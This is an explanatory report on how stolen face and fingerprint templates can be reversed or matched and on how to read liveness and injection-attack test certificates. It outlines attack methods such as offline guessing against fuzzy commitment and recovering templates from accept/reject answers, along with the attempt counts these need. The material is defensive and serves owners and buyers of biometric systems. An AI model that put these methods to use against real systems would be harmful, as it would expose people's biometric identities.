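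*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) distinguishes four tests of a rebuilt face, according to whether the attacked system stores the same photo or another one and whether it uses the same matcher. The table groups some of Shen, Gan and Xia's results by these tests. All the templates came from ArcFace, and the false match rate (FMR) was 0.1%. AgeDB contains photos of famous people at very different ages.

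| Matcher under attack | LFW, same photo | LFW, another photo | AgeDB, same photo | AgeDB, another photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 33.0% |
| ElasticFace | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 24.9% |
| AdaFace | 86.0% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 8.3% |
| FaceNet | 80.7% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 14.3% |

A thief who steals a template from one company and attacks the same person's account at another will usually have to match a different photo, and perhaps get past a different matcher. The attack still worked most of the time on the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dataset, but much less often when the photos were taken years apart. Genuine photos taken that far apart would also match less often, so the generator doesn't explain the whole drop.

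The rebuilt faces may also convince people. In a survey with 156 valid responses, participants picked the original of a rebuilt face from four photos 92% of the time. But the other three photos showed randomly chosen people, so participants might have needed only a rough match in age and sex.

Shen, Gan and Xia assume that the thief can only query the matcher, but calculating the first part of their loss normally requires the matcher's weights. This probably matters little, because *Breaking High Confidence* lists earlier attacks that needed only queries and succeeded 94–98% of the time at the same FMR. It also describes an attack at much stricter thresholds that uses no template, only 100 similarity scores for an enrolled person. At an FMR of one in a million, the rebuilt faces passed 33–89% of the time on open-source matchers. Amazon's service accepted 92.8% of them at the setting Amazon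 recommends for police work. A thief with the template should do at least as well.

Buying a more accurate matcher doesn't solve the problem. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) found that more accurate matchers were more vulnerable to reconstruction, presumably because their embeddings keep more information about identity.

### Templates from an unknown matcher

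In all those template attacks, the thief knew which matcher had made the template. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested attacks without that knowledge by giving generators trained for ArcFace templates the templates of other matchers. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the resulting faces matched the original photo about 0.1% of the time, which is as often as a stranger's face would. Two matchers can arrange people's templates in much the same way but with the whole arrangement rotated, so a generator trained for one produces the wrong face from the other's templates.

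The team then trained a single generator on templates from five matchers. It succeeded 88–99% of the time on those five and 25–37% of the time on six others not used in training. With another photo of the same person, the rate on those six fell to 15–17%.

The results on unseen matchers are hard to explain. The team reasons that matchers trained with similar losses produce similarly distributed templates, but this similarity doesn't reveal how a new matcher's templates are oriented. A generator trained only on ArcFace also failed on CurricularFace and ElasticFace, even though the team puts all three in the same family. Somebody should repeat the test with matchers known to share no starting weights.

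An owner can't count on a thief's ignorance. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) treats theft of the whole device, including the matching software and every secret stored on it, as a realistic threat.

### Revocable transforms

Template protection is meant to make a stolen record useless and replaceable. ISO/IEC sets three main requirements. Irreversibility means nobody can use the record to learn anything about the original trait. Unlinkability means nobody can tell that two records belong to the same person. Renewability means the owner can make several unlinkable records from one trait, each of which can still be used to recognise the person.

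Nalini Ratha and co-workers proposed revocable transforms in 2001. A system using this method distorts each sample in a repeatable way set by a key and stores only the distorted version. At the next visit, it distorts the new sample in the same way and compares the result with the stored version. After a theft, the owner changes the key and makes a new record.

BioHashing applies this idea to embeddings. A key determines a set of random directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and each bit of the record shows on which side of one direction the embedding *v* lies:

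$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_i \cdot v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two embeddings separated by an angle θ differ, on average, in a fraction θ/180° of the bits. With 128 bits, two photos of the same person whose embeddings are 30 degrees apart would differ in about 21 bits, and photos of two strangers whose embeddings are 90 degrees apart would differ in about 64.

The record is irreversible only while the key is secret. Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020), in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, trained a network to turn such bits back into embeddings, assuming the thief knew the directions. On almost 6,000 new images, every recovered embedding was close enough to the original to match at a false match rate of 0.1%. A thief who can recover embeddings this way can also link two records of the same person.

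*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) suggests keeping several equally good matchers and moving a victim to a different one after a theft, so that the stolen numbers no longer match. But a thief who rebuilds a face from those numbers can show it to the new matcher. In the LFW results above, this succeeded 60–94% of the time even against a different photo of the victim.

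Shortening the record also reduces accuracy. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) reports that, at a false match rate of 0.1%, the system rejected 29% of genuine comparisons with 64-bit records and 35% with 128-bit records. These figures are rough, since the test included only 55 people and the longer record should not have done worse.

### Fuzzy commitment

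Websites store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse. Hashing doesn't work directly for faces, because two photos of one person never give exactly the same bits, and changing one bit changes the whole hash. Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg's 1999 fuzzy commitment scheme uses an error-correcting code to remove the differences before hashing.

In this example, the code repeats each bit of a two-bit secret three times. ⊕ compares two strings and gives 1 wherever they differ.

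| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The enrolled face gives bits *b* | | 101100 |
| The system picks the random secret 10 and encodes it as *c* | 1→111, 0→000 | 111000 |
| It stores *z* and a hash of *c*, then deletes *b* and *c* | 101100 ⊕ 111000 | *z* = 010100 |
| The same person returns, with one bit changed | 001100 ⊕ 010100 | 011000 |
| A majority vote in each group of three corrects the error | 011→111, 000→000 | 111000, so the hash matches |
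| A stranger tries, with three bits different | 110110 ⊕ 010100 | 100010 |
| The vote gives the wrong codeword | 100→000, 010→000 | 000000, so the hash differs |

In this example, anyone who has *z* knows that *b* must be one of four strings, one for each possible secret. Someone who also knows what bits real faces produce can tell which of the four strings are likely, and therefore which secrets are likely. If the bits of a face were random, *z* alone would reveal nothing about which secret the system had picked.

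A real system uses far more bits, so the thief guesses with real faces instead. The thief turns public photos into bits, combines each string with the stolen *z*, corrects the errors and checks the hash. The thief does this on their own computer, where no liveness check or limit on attempts applies. Keller and colleagues attacked 300 accounts with the faces of 5,449 other people at a false match rate of 0.1%. They opened 96% of the accounts with FaceNet or LightCNN, and 75% with Dlib.

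If every guess had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, 5,449 guesses would have opened 99.6% of the templates (1 − 0.999⁵⁴⁴⁹). The real share was lower because some people resemble many others and some resemble almost nobody. A correct guess also reveals the victim's exact bits, since *b* = *c* ⊕ *z*. Keller and colleagues used those bits to rebuild faces, and more than 78% of the rebuilt faces passed in the easiest test. Fuzzy commitment therefore failed the requirements of irreversibility and unlinkability.

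Papers on newer schemes claim much greater security. *WiFaKey* (2024) claims 87–132 bits on LFW, depending on the matcher. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking the scheme. But a thief who can check guesses offline needs to try only about 1/FMR faces to open a typical account, where FMR is the false match rate. That is about 10 bits at an FMR of 0.1% and 20 bits at one in a million. Reaching 87 bits against this attack would require strangers to match less than once in 2⁸⁷ comparisons, a rate too low for any face test to confirm. The claimed figures presumably measure resistance to a different attack.

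Fuzzy extractors derive a stable key from varying readings of a biometric trait. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) shows that a fuzzy extractor can meet the standard security definition even though its key reveals the input.

Reissuing a stolen record can also help an attacker. IronMask applies fuzzy commitment directly to embeddings on the sphere, with a claimed security of at least 115 bits. *Hypersphere Secure Sketch Revisited* (2024) presents an attack on IronMask that combines several records of the same face. If the replacement is also stolen, it may give an attacker a second record to combine with the first.

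*From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) describes a scheme that makes it simple to reissue a stored record. The scheme turns a face into a bit string *T*, combines it with a string *I* chosen for each application, and stores only the hash *h*(*T* ⊕ *I*). A new *I* gives an unrelated record without changing the matcher. But *T* stays the same, so anyone who knows it can calculate the new record once they obtain the new *I*.

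### Comparison under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For embeddings of length one, the similarity score is just a sum of products:

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j q_j$$

The server stores the encrypted template *f* and calculates the encrypted score for a new embedding *q*. A separate machine holds the secret key and decrypts only the score, or only the answer "match" or "no match". The calculation is the same as without encryption, so accuracy hardly drops, but each comparison takes more computation.

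*IDFace* (2025) argues that its encrypted records meet all three requirements if a thief takes the database but not the key. A thief who also has the key can decrypt the records to recover the original templates. Accordingly, ISO/IEC does not count data as a protected identifier if someone can decrypt it before comparison.

Encryption also doesn't hide the system's answers. On the sphere, the embeddings that a system accepts form a round cap with the victim's template at its centre, so an attacker who locates enough points on the edge can calculate the centre. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, did this using only "accept" and "reject" answers. The average number of attempts is

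$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}} + Pd$$

The first term is the number of attempts needed to find one accepted embedding, and *P* is the number needed to locate each edge point. With an FMR of 0.1%, *P* = 20 and *d* = 512, the total is about 11,200 attempts. The attack recovered 98–100% of templates almost exactly.

Knowing what faces look like let attackers succeed with far fewer attempts. An attacker who used a face generator to rule out embeddings that no real face would produce needed about 2,000 attempts. If the system returned scores, an attacker who chose the directions in which faces vary most needed about 50, while random directions had not worked after 500.

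Fifty directions may be too few for a stronger matcher. In *Breaking High Confidence*, embeddings recovered using the best 100 directions had an average similarity to the original of only 0.64, where 1 is perfect. An earlier set of 100 directions, chosen without considering how faces vary, reached 0.53, so knowing the distribution helped there too.

Rahimi and colleagues assume that the attacker has the matcher and can submit any list of numbers as if it were an embedding from the camera. A traveller at a gate can't do this, but someone who controls a phone or a sensor might. The system's owner should accept embeddings only from authenticated devices. A limit of ten attempts a day would spread the 2,000 attempts over 200 days. A strict threshold also helps. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the first success alone would take about a million attempts, unless the attacker already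 has the victim's photo.

| Method | Irreversible and unlinkable | Renewable | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable transform | Only while the key is secret | Yes, with a new key | Small to large, depending on the transform |
| Fuzzy commitment | Not if the thief can test guesses offline | Partly, as several records may help the thief | Often large when embeddings become bits |
| Comparison under encryption | Only while the key is secret and attempts are limited | Yes, with a new key | Little or none |

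### When the thief can present the trait itself

A new template has to match the same person, so it will also match a good enough copy of that person's face or finger. The three methods protect the database, but they don't stop an attacker from making such a copy from a photo that was already public or a fingerprint image that leaked.

A victim whose fingerprint was copied can enrol a finger that wasn't in the leaked records. This works at most nine times, and not at all if the thief has all ten prints. A face can't be replaced this way, and ordinary surgery rarely stops a good matcher from recognising it.

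A device-bound key is usually a better remedy. The victim's phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in a protected chip. To log in to a bank, the victim unlocks that key with a finger or face, and the phone uses it to sign a random message from the bank. The bank checks the signature with the public key and never receives a biometric. An attacker with a copied fingerprint also needs the phone, and the bank can replace the key after a theft.

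Match-on-card systems use the same principle, but the comparison runs on a card that the person carries. The system in *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification* returns only a decision, and the person must enrol again if its key is changed. At the error rates reported above, though, about a third of genuine users would have to go to staff.

If the owner can't add a key, the liveness check has to stop the copy on its own. Suppose a matcher accepts a copied face 95% of the time and the liveness check misses 5% of such copies. If these errors are independent, one attempt succeeds 4.75% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds about 22% of the time. Five strangers using their own faces at a false match rate of 0.1% would have a combined chance of about 0.5%. An owner who learns of a leak should therefore test the liveness check on copies made from the kind of data that leaked,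 allow fewer attempts, and make sure nobody can inject an image behind the camera.

Knowing who was affected also helps, because the owner can then ask only those people for an additional factor. OPM at first missed about 4.5 million of the people whose fingerprints were stolen, because their prints were in old archives. Deleting raw images once they are no longer needed leaves less for a thief to copy and fewer people to warn.

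## Reading a certificate or test report

Few owners can run all of these tests themselves, so most depend on a certificate or laboratory letter from the supplier. Some letters are based on fewer than 50 attacks and others on several hundred. A "pass" may mean only that the laboratory followed the right procedure. A buyer has to find out which attacks the laboratory tried, how many times it tried them, and who decided what counted as a pass.

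### Who sets the pass mark

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing liveness checks. It defines how to run a test and report the error rates, APCER and BPCER, but sets no maximum for either, so a laboratory can follow the standard and still report a very poor result. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* quotes the Australian laboratory BixeLab as confirming that a product "was tested in compliance with" the standard. A reader can't tell from that statement how well the product did.

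The laboratory or a separate scheme sets any pass mark. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes log-in standards, sets numeric limits. CEN's *Requirements for biometric products* (2026), a European document that took effect in May 2026, defines profiles for different uses, each with its own passing criteria. Laboratories also grade attacks by difficulty, but "Level 3" in one scheme may not match "Level 3" in another.

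A letter may also omit the share of genuine users that the system rejects. In its *Advance Intelligence PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024), the laboratory iBeta gives an attack success rate of 0% but refers readers to the final report for the rejection rate. A check that rejected everybody would also stop every attack, so a buyer needs that report.

### Injection tests

The European specification for injection attacks is CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), usually called CEN/TS 18099. In *Injection attack*, its editor, Carta (2025), describes a method similar to a penetration test, in which the laboratory looks for an attack that gets through, tries to reproduce it, and then rates how difficult it was. The specification has three levels, Basic, Substantial and High, which require different numbers of attacks and days of testing.

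An attack's rating depends on factors such as the time and expertise it takes. A specialist at iBeta points out in a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), that the rating can fall as technology makes the attack easier. An attack that is too difficult for a Substantial test today might belong in that test two years from now, and a Substantial certificate issued today would not cover it.

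The specification excludes presentation attacks and doesn't assess cryptographic parts such as secure chips, according to its Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). A buyer who worries about both masks and injected video therefore needs two test results. Suppliers sometimes confuse the two standards. Namirial's *Why ETSI TS 119 461 certification matters for remote onboarding* reverses them, listing ISO/IEC 30107-3 for injection attacks and CEN/TS 18099 for presentation attacks. A buyer would have to read the certificates to know whether the mistake is only on the web page.

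CEN approved its specification provisionally, for an initial three years. The international successor will be ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Its first working draft appeared in April 2025, ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft in June 2026, and iBeta expects publication in 2027, so no supplier can have passed the finished standard yet. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, the standard may include a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory must try, which would make results easier to compare.

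The NIST-run US programme that accredits BixeLab doesn't currently accredit any laboratory for CEN/TS 18099, so BixeLab describes its injection tests as "in close alignment with" the specification. No accreditor has checked that BixeLab carries out these tests correctly, though they may be as thorough as accredited ones.

### The European deadlines

The European standards organisation ETSI writes rules for trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. These companies must verify their customers' identities, often through a phone camera. ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025) requires that an accredited laboratory test the defences used in remote checks against both kinds of attack before the end of 2026, and at least every two years after that.

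For injection attacks, a company needs CEN/TS 18099's Substantial level for ordinary checks and its High level for stricter ones. For presentation attacks, the laboratory has to use ISO/IEC 19989-3, so a letter that mentions only ISO/IEC 30107-3 isn't enough. ETSI doesn't make clear whether the laboratory's accreditation must specifically cover the injection test. A company with a result "in close alignment" should ask its auditor before relying on it.

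ETSI sets no maximum APCER because it expects the technology to improve quickly. Instead, each company states its own targets, which must be at least as good as industry best practice. A company must meet its target for attacks accepted, but is only recommended to meet its target for genuine users rejected. Two companies can therefore both conform with different error rates, so a buyer should ask for the targets as well as the certificate.

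The legal timetable has three dates. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* gives 21 May 2026 as the date by which qualified trust services, the most strictly regulated kind, had to comply with the EU's amended law on electronic identity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (European Commission, 2025) makes ETSI's document the reference standard for these services' identity checks, but applies only from 19 August 2027. ETSI's own date, the end of 2026, falls between the two. Singal (2026) reported in October that it still stood, in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*.

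A company without these tests at the start of 2027 can't properly claim to meet ETSI's current rules, even though the Commission's regulation won't yet apply. Whether it has broken the law by then is a question for its national supervisor. (Border gates fall outside these rules, but an agency could borrow them for a contract.)

### American guidelines and tests

NIST's matcher rankings measure matching errors on stored photographs of ordinary people, so a high rank is not evidence that a matcher resists attacks. NIST's identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, now require injection attack detection, according to iProov (2026), which sells face verification. Buyers are better off reading the requirement in NIST's own text, because suppliers have an interest in how buyers interpret it.

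The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests remote identity checks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the department was extending the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. A supplier's result from before the extension doesn't show how its product handles either.

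On 5 March 2026, IDEMIA Public Security announced that it was the only supplier to meet all of the department's thresholds for presentation attack detection. A week later, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) narrowed the claim to *active* detection, which requires the user to do something, such as turn their head. The company says the first version was accurate when published and that the department had since introduced new tests. The original wording remains online elsewhere, so a buyer could easily find the broader claim without the correction.

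### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 attempts and no successes, the limit is 1.0%. The limits in the table for published results follow from the same reasoning, though the test in which some attacks succeeded needs a slightly longer calculation.

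| Product tested by BixeLab | Type of attack | Attempts | Successes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTec, 2025 | Injection | 48 | 0 | 6.1% |
| Aware, 2026, company's figure | Injection | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Aware, 2026, trade press figure | Injection | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Neurotechnology | Presentation | 390 | 2 | 1.6% |

The FaceTec figures come from BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025), and the Neurotechnology figures come from Biometric Update's *From Alibaba to Zoloz liveness confirmation crucial for biometrics providers*. All three suppliers can advertise an attack success rate below 1%, but the FaceTec test was too small to rule out a true rate of 5%.

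If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Injection attacks are easy to repeat once someone has found a way in. ETSI requires a limit on retries, but a criminal with many stolen identities could start again under each one. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1%, a laboratory would need to make about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

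### Repeated attempts with the same fake

Attempts are rarely independent. If a liveness check rejects a particular mask once, it will probably reject the same mask again a minute later. Suppose a laboratory makes ten fakes and presents each one 30 times. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attempts with the same fake. For *n* attempts in groups of *m*, a standard approximation gives the number of independent attempts that would provide the same information:

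$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

In the last row, each fake either always works or never does, so the laboratory has learned only that ten fakes failed. A test with no successes can't show which row applies, because every result is the same. The laboratory has to limit the problem in advance by making more fakes and presenting each one fewer times. A report should give the number of fakes, the number of people they imitate and the number of attempts with each fake.

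### Averages over types of attack

An average can hide a type of attack that always works, which is why ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines APCER separately for each type. For example, a laboratory might try nine types of attack 33 times each and a tenth, more expensive type three times. If the first nine always fail and the tenth always succeeds, the laboratory could truthfully report that the product stopped 99% of 300 attacks.

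BixeLab used six attack types in the Neurotechnology test. If it divided the 390 attempts evenly, each type had 65. If both successes came from one type, that type's measured rate would be 3.1%, six times the average, with an upper limit of about 9%. The same issue affects smaller liveness tests. BixeLab's test of TrueID, which it described as tested "in compliance", used 100 attacks of four types, or about 25 of each. Even if all 25 attacks of one type had failed, the upper limit for that type would be 11%.

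### What Aware's clean result supports

In the 2026 injection test, BixeLab tried ten types of fake image or video against Aware's liveness software. Aware's *Beyond Liveness Detection* reports 300 injection attempts, none successful, and 300 genuine transactions, none rejected. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports 600 attacks, using four injection methods, out of 900 tests. Since 600 attacks plus 300 genuine transactions makes 900, the figure of 600 may be right, but confirming it would require the laboratory's report.

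With either number, a buyer may conclude that the tested version blocked every injection BixeLab tried and rejected no genuine users in the same test. That is useful evidence, particularly because some attacks used phones the testers had modified to hide signs of tampering. If the attempts were independent and typical of what attackers do, injections probably succeed less than 1% of the time against that version.

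The evidence for each type is weaker. An even split of 300 attempts gives 30 per type and an upper limit of 9.5%. If the laboratory combined every type of fake with every method of injection, each of the 40 combinations had only seven or eight attempts, and the limit for each is about a third. A buyer also can't apply any of these limits to a type of attack that the laboratory didn't try, which is what an informed attacker would look for.

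In a second 2026 result, no attack succeeded because the fakes never reached the system. iProov reports that the laboratory Ingenium spent 40 days testing iProov's system with at least three injection methods and 15 fakes, and none of the methods worked. This is good evidence that those methods were hard to use, but it doesn't show whether the system would recognise a deepfake delivered another way.

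The 3/*n* rule is little help with a result like iProov's, because a route into the software either exists or doesn't, and repeating a failed attack another hundred times adds almost no information. The number of days spent testing, the testers' skill and their access to the software matter more. Carta himself notes that no system is invulnerable, so a buyer should treat a pass as an estimate of the effort an attacker would need.

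### Questions to ask about any report

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What did the tester know about the training data, the model and the defences? | A clean result from an uninformed tester says little about an informed attacker |
| Did the supplier know the types of attack beforehand? | The supplier may have trained on them |
| Could the tester change the attack after seeing it fail? | A fixed list of attacks measures only that list |
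| Which version, devices and settings did the laboratory test? | A retrained model or a new threshold may behave differently |
| How many genuine users did the system reject, and after how many tries? | Strict settings can stop attacks by turning customers away |
| How many earlier tests did the product fail? | Suppliers usually publish only the passes |

The first question matters most when attackers know the training data. A laboratory that knows which fakes the developer trained on can test with different ones. The best result to ask for covers a type of attack that was missing from the training data and that the supplier learned about only after the test. Ideally, it is reported separately from the results for familiar types.

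A test result can change completely depending on whether the tester could adapt the attacks, as it did for the patch-covering defence PatchZero. The CEN method allows more adaptation than a fixed list of masks because the laboratory searches for a weakness, but the buyer should still ask how long the search lasted and whether the tester saw scores or only final decisions.

The version matters because suppliers update their software far more often than laboratories test it. iBeta's 2024 letter covers version 3.1.6.5 of Advance Intelligence's Android software, on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A recent BixeLab test of what appears to be the same product covered version 4.1.5. BixeLab advises, in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, that a result applies only to the attacks, procedure and implementation in the test. If a supplier retrains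 its model every month and has it tested every two years, the laboratory tests only one of every 24 versions. A contract can require the supplier to repeat at least a short test after each retraining.

Rejections of genuine users need the same statistical care as attacks. In the FaceTec test, one of 50 genuine presentations failed, but the reported rejection rate was 0% because the user succeeded on a retry. That is reasonable if real customers also get a retry, but attackers then get one too, so the laboratory should count an attack as successful if either try works. At iProov's 1.3% rejection rate, the system would turn away about 130 of every 10,000 genuine customers.

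The number of people matters as much as the number of presentations. In the TrueID test, eight people made 40 genuine presentations. Even if the software had accepted all 40, a group that small could easily have included nobody whose face, glasses or headscarf would cause a false rejection.

A product that lets through 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 attempts in a test. If its supplier runs the test five times with new attacks each time, the chance of at least one such result rises to 22%. Retesting is legitimate after the supplier has fixed a fault, but a buyer should see the failed reports and the list of fixes.

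The agency could answer few of these questions about the airport gate from a letter about a phone app, because the gate has a different camera, fixed lighting and staff nearby, and travellers can't modify its software. The agency could use the supplier's letter to choose which products to try, then ask a laboratory to attack the installed gate with types of fake that the supplier hasn't seen.
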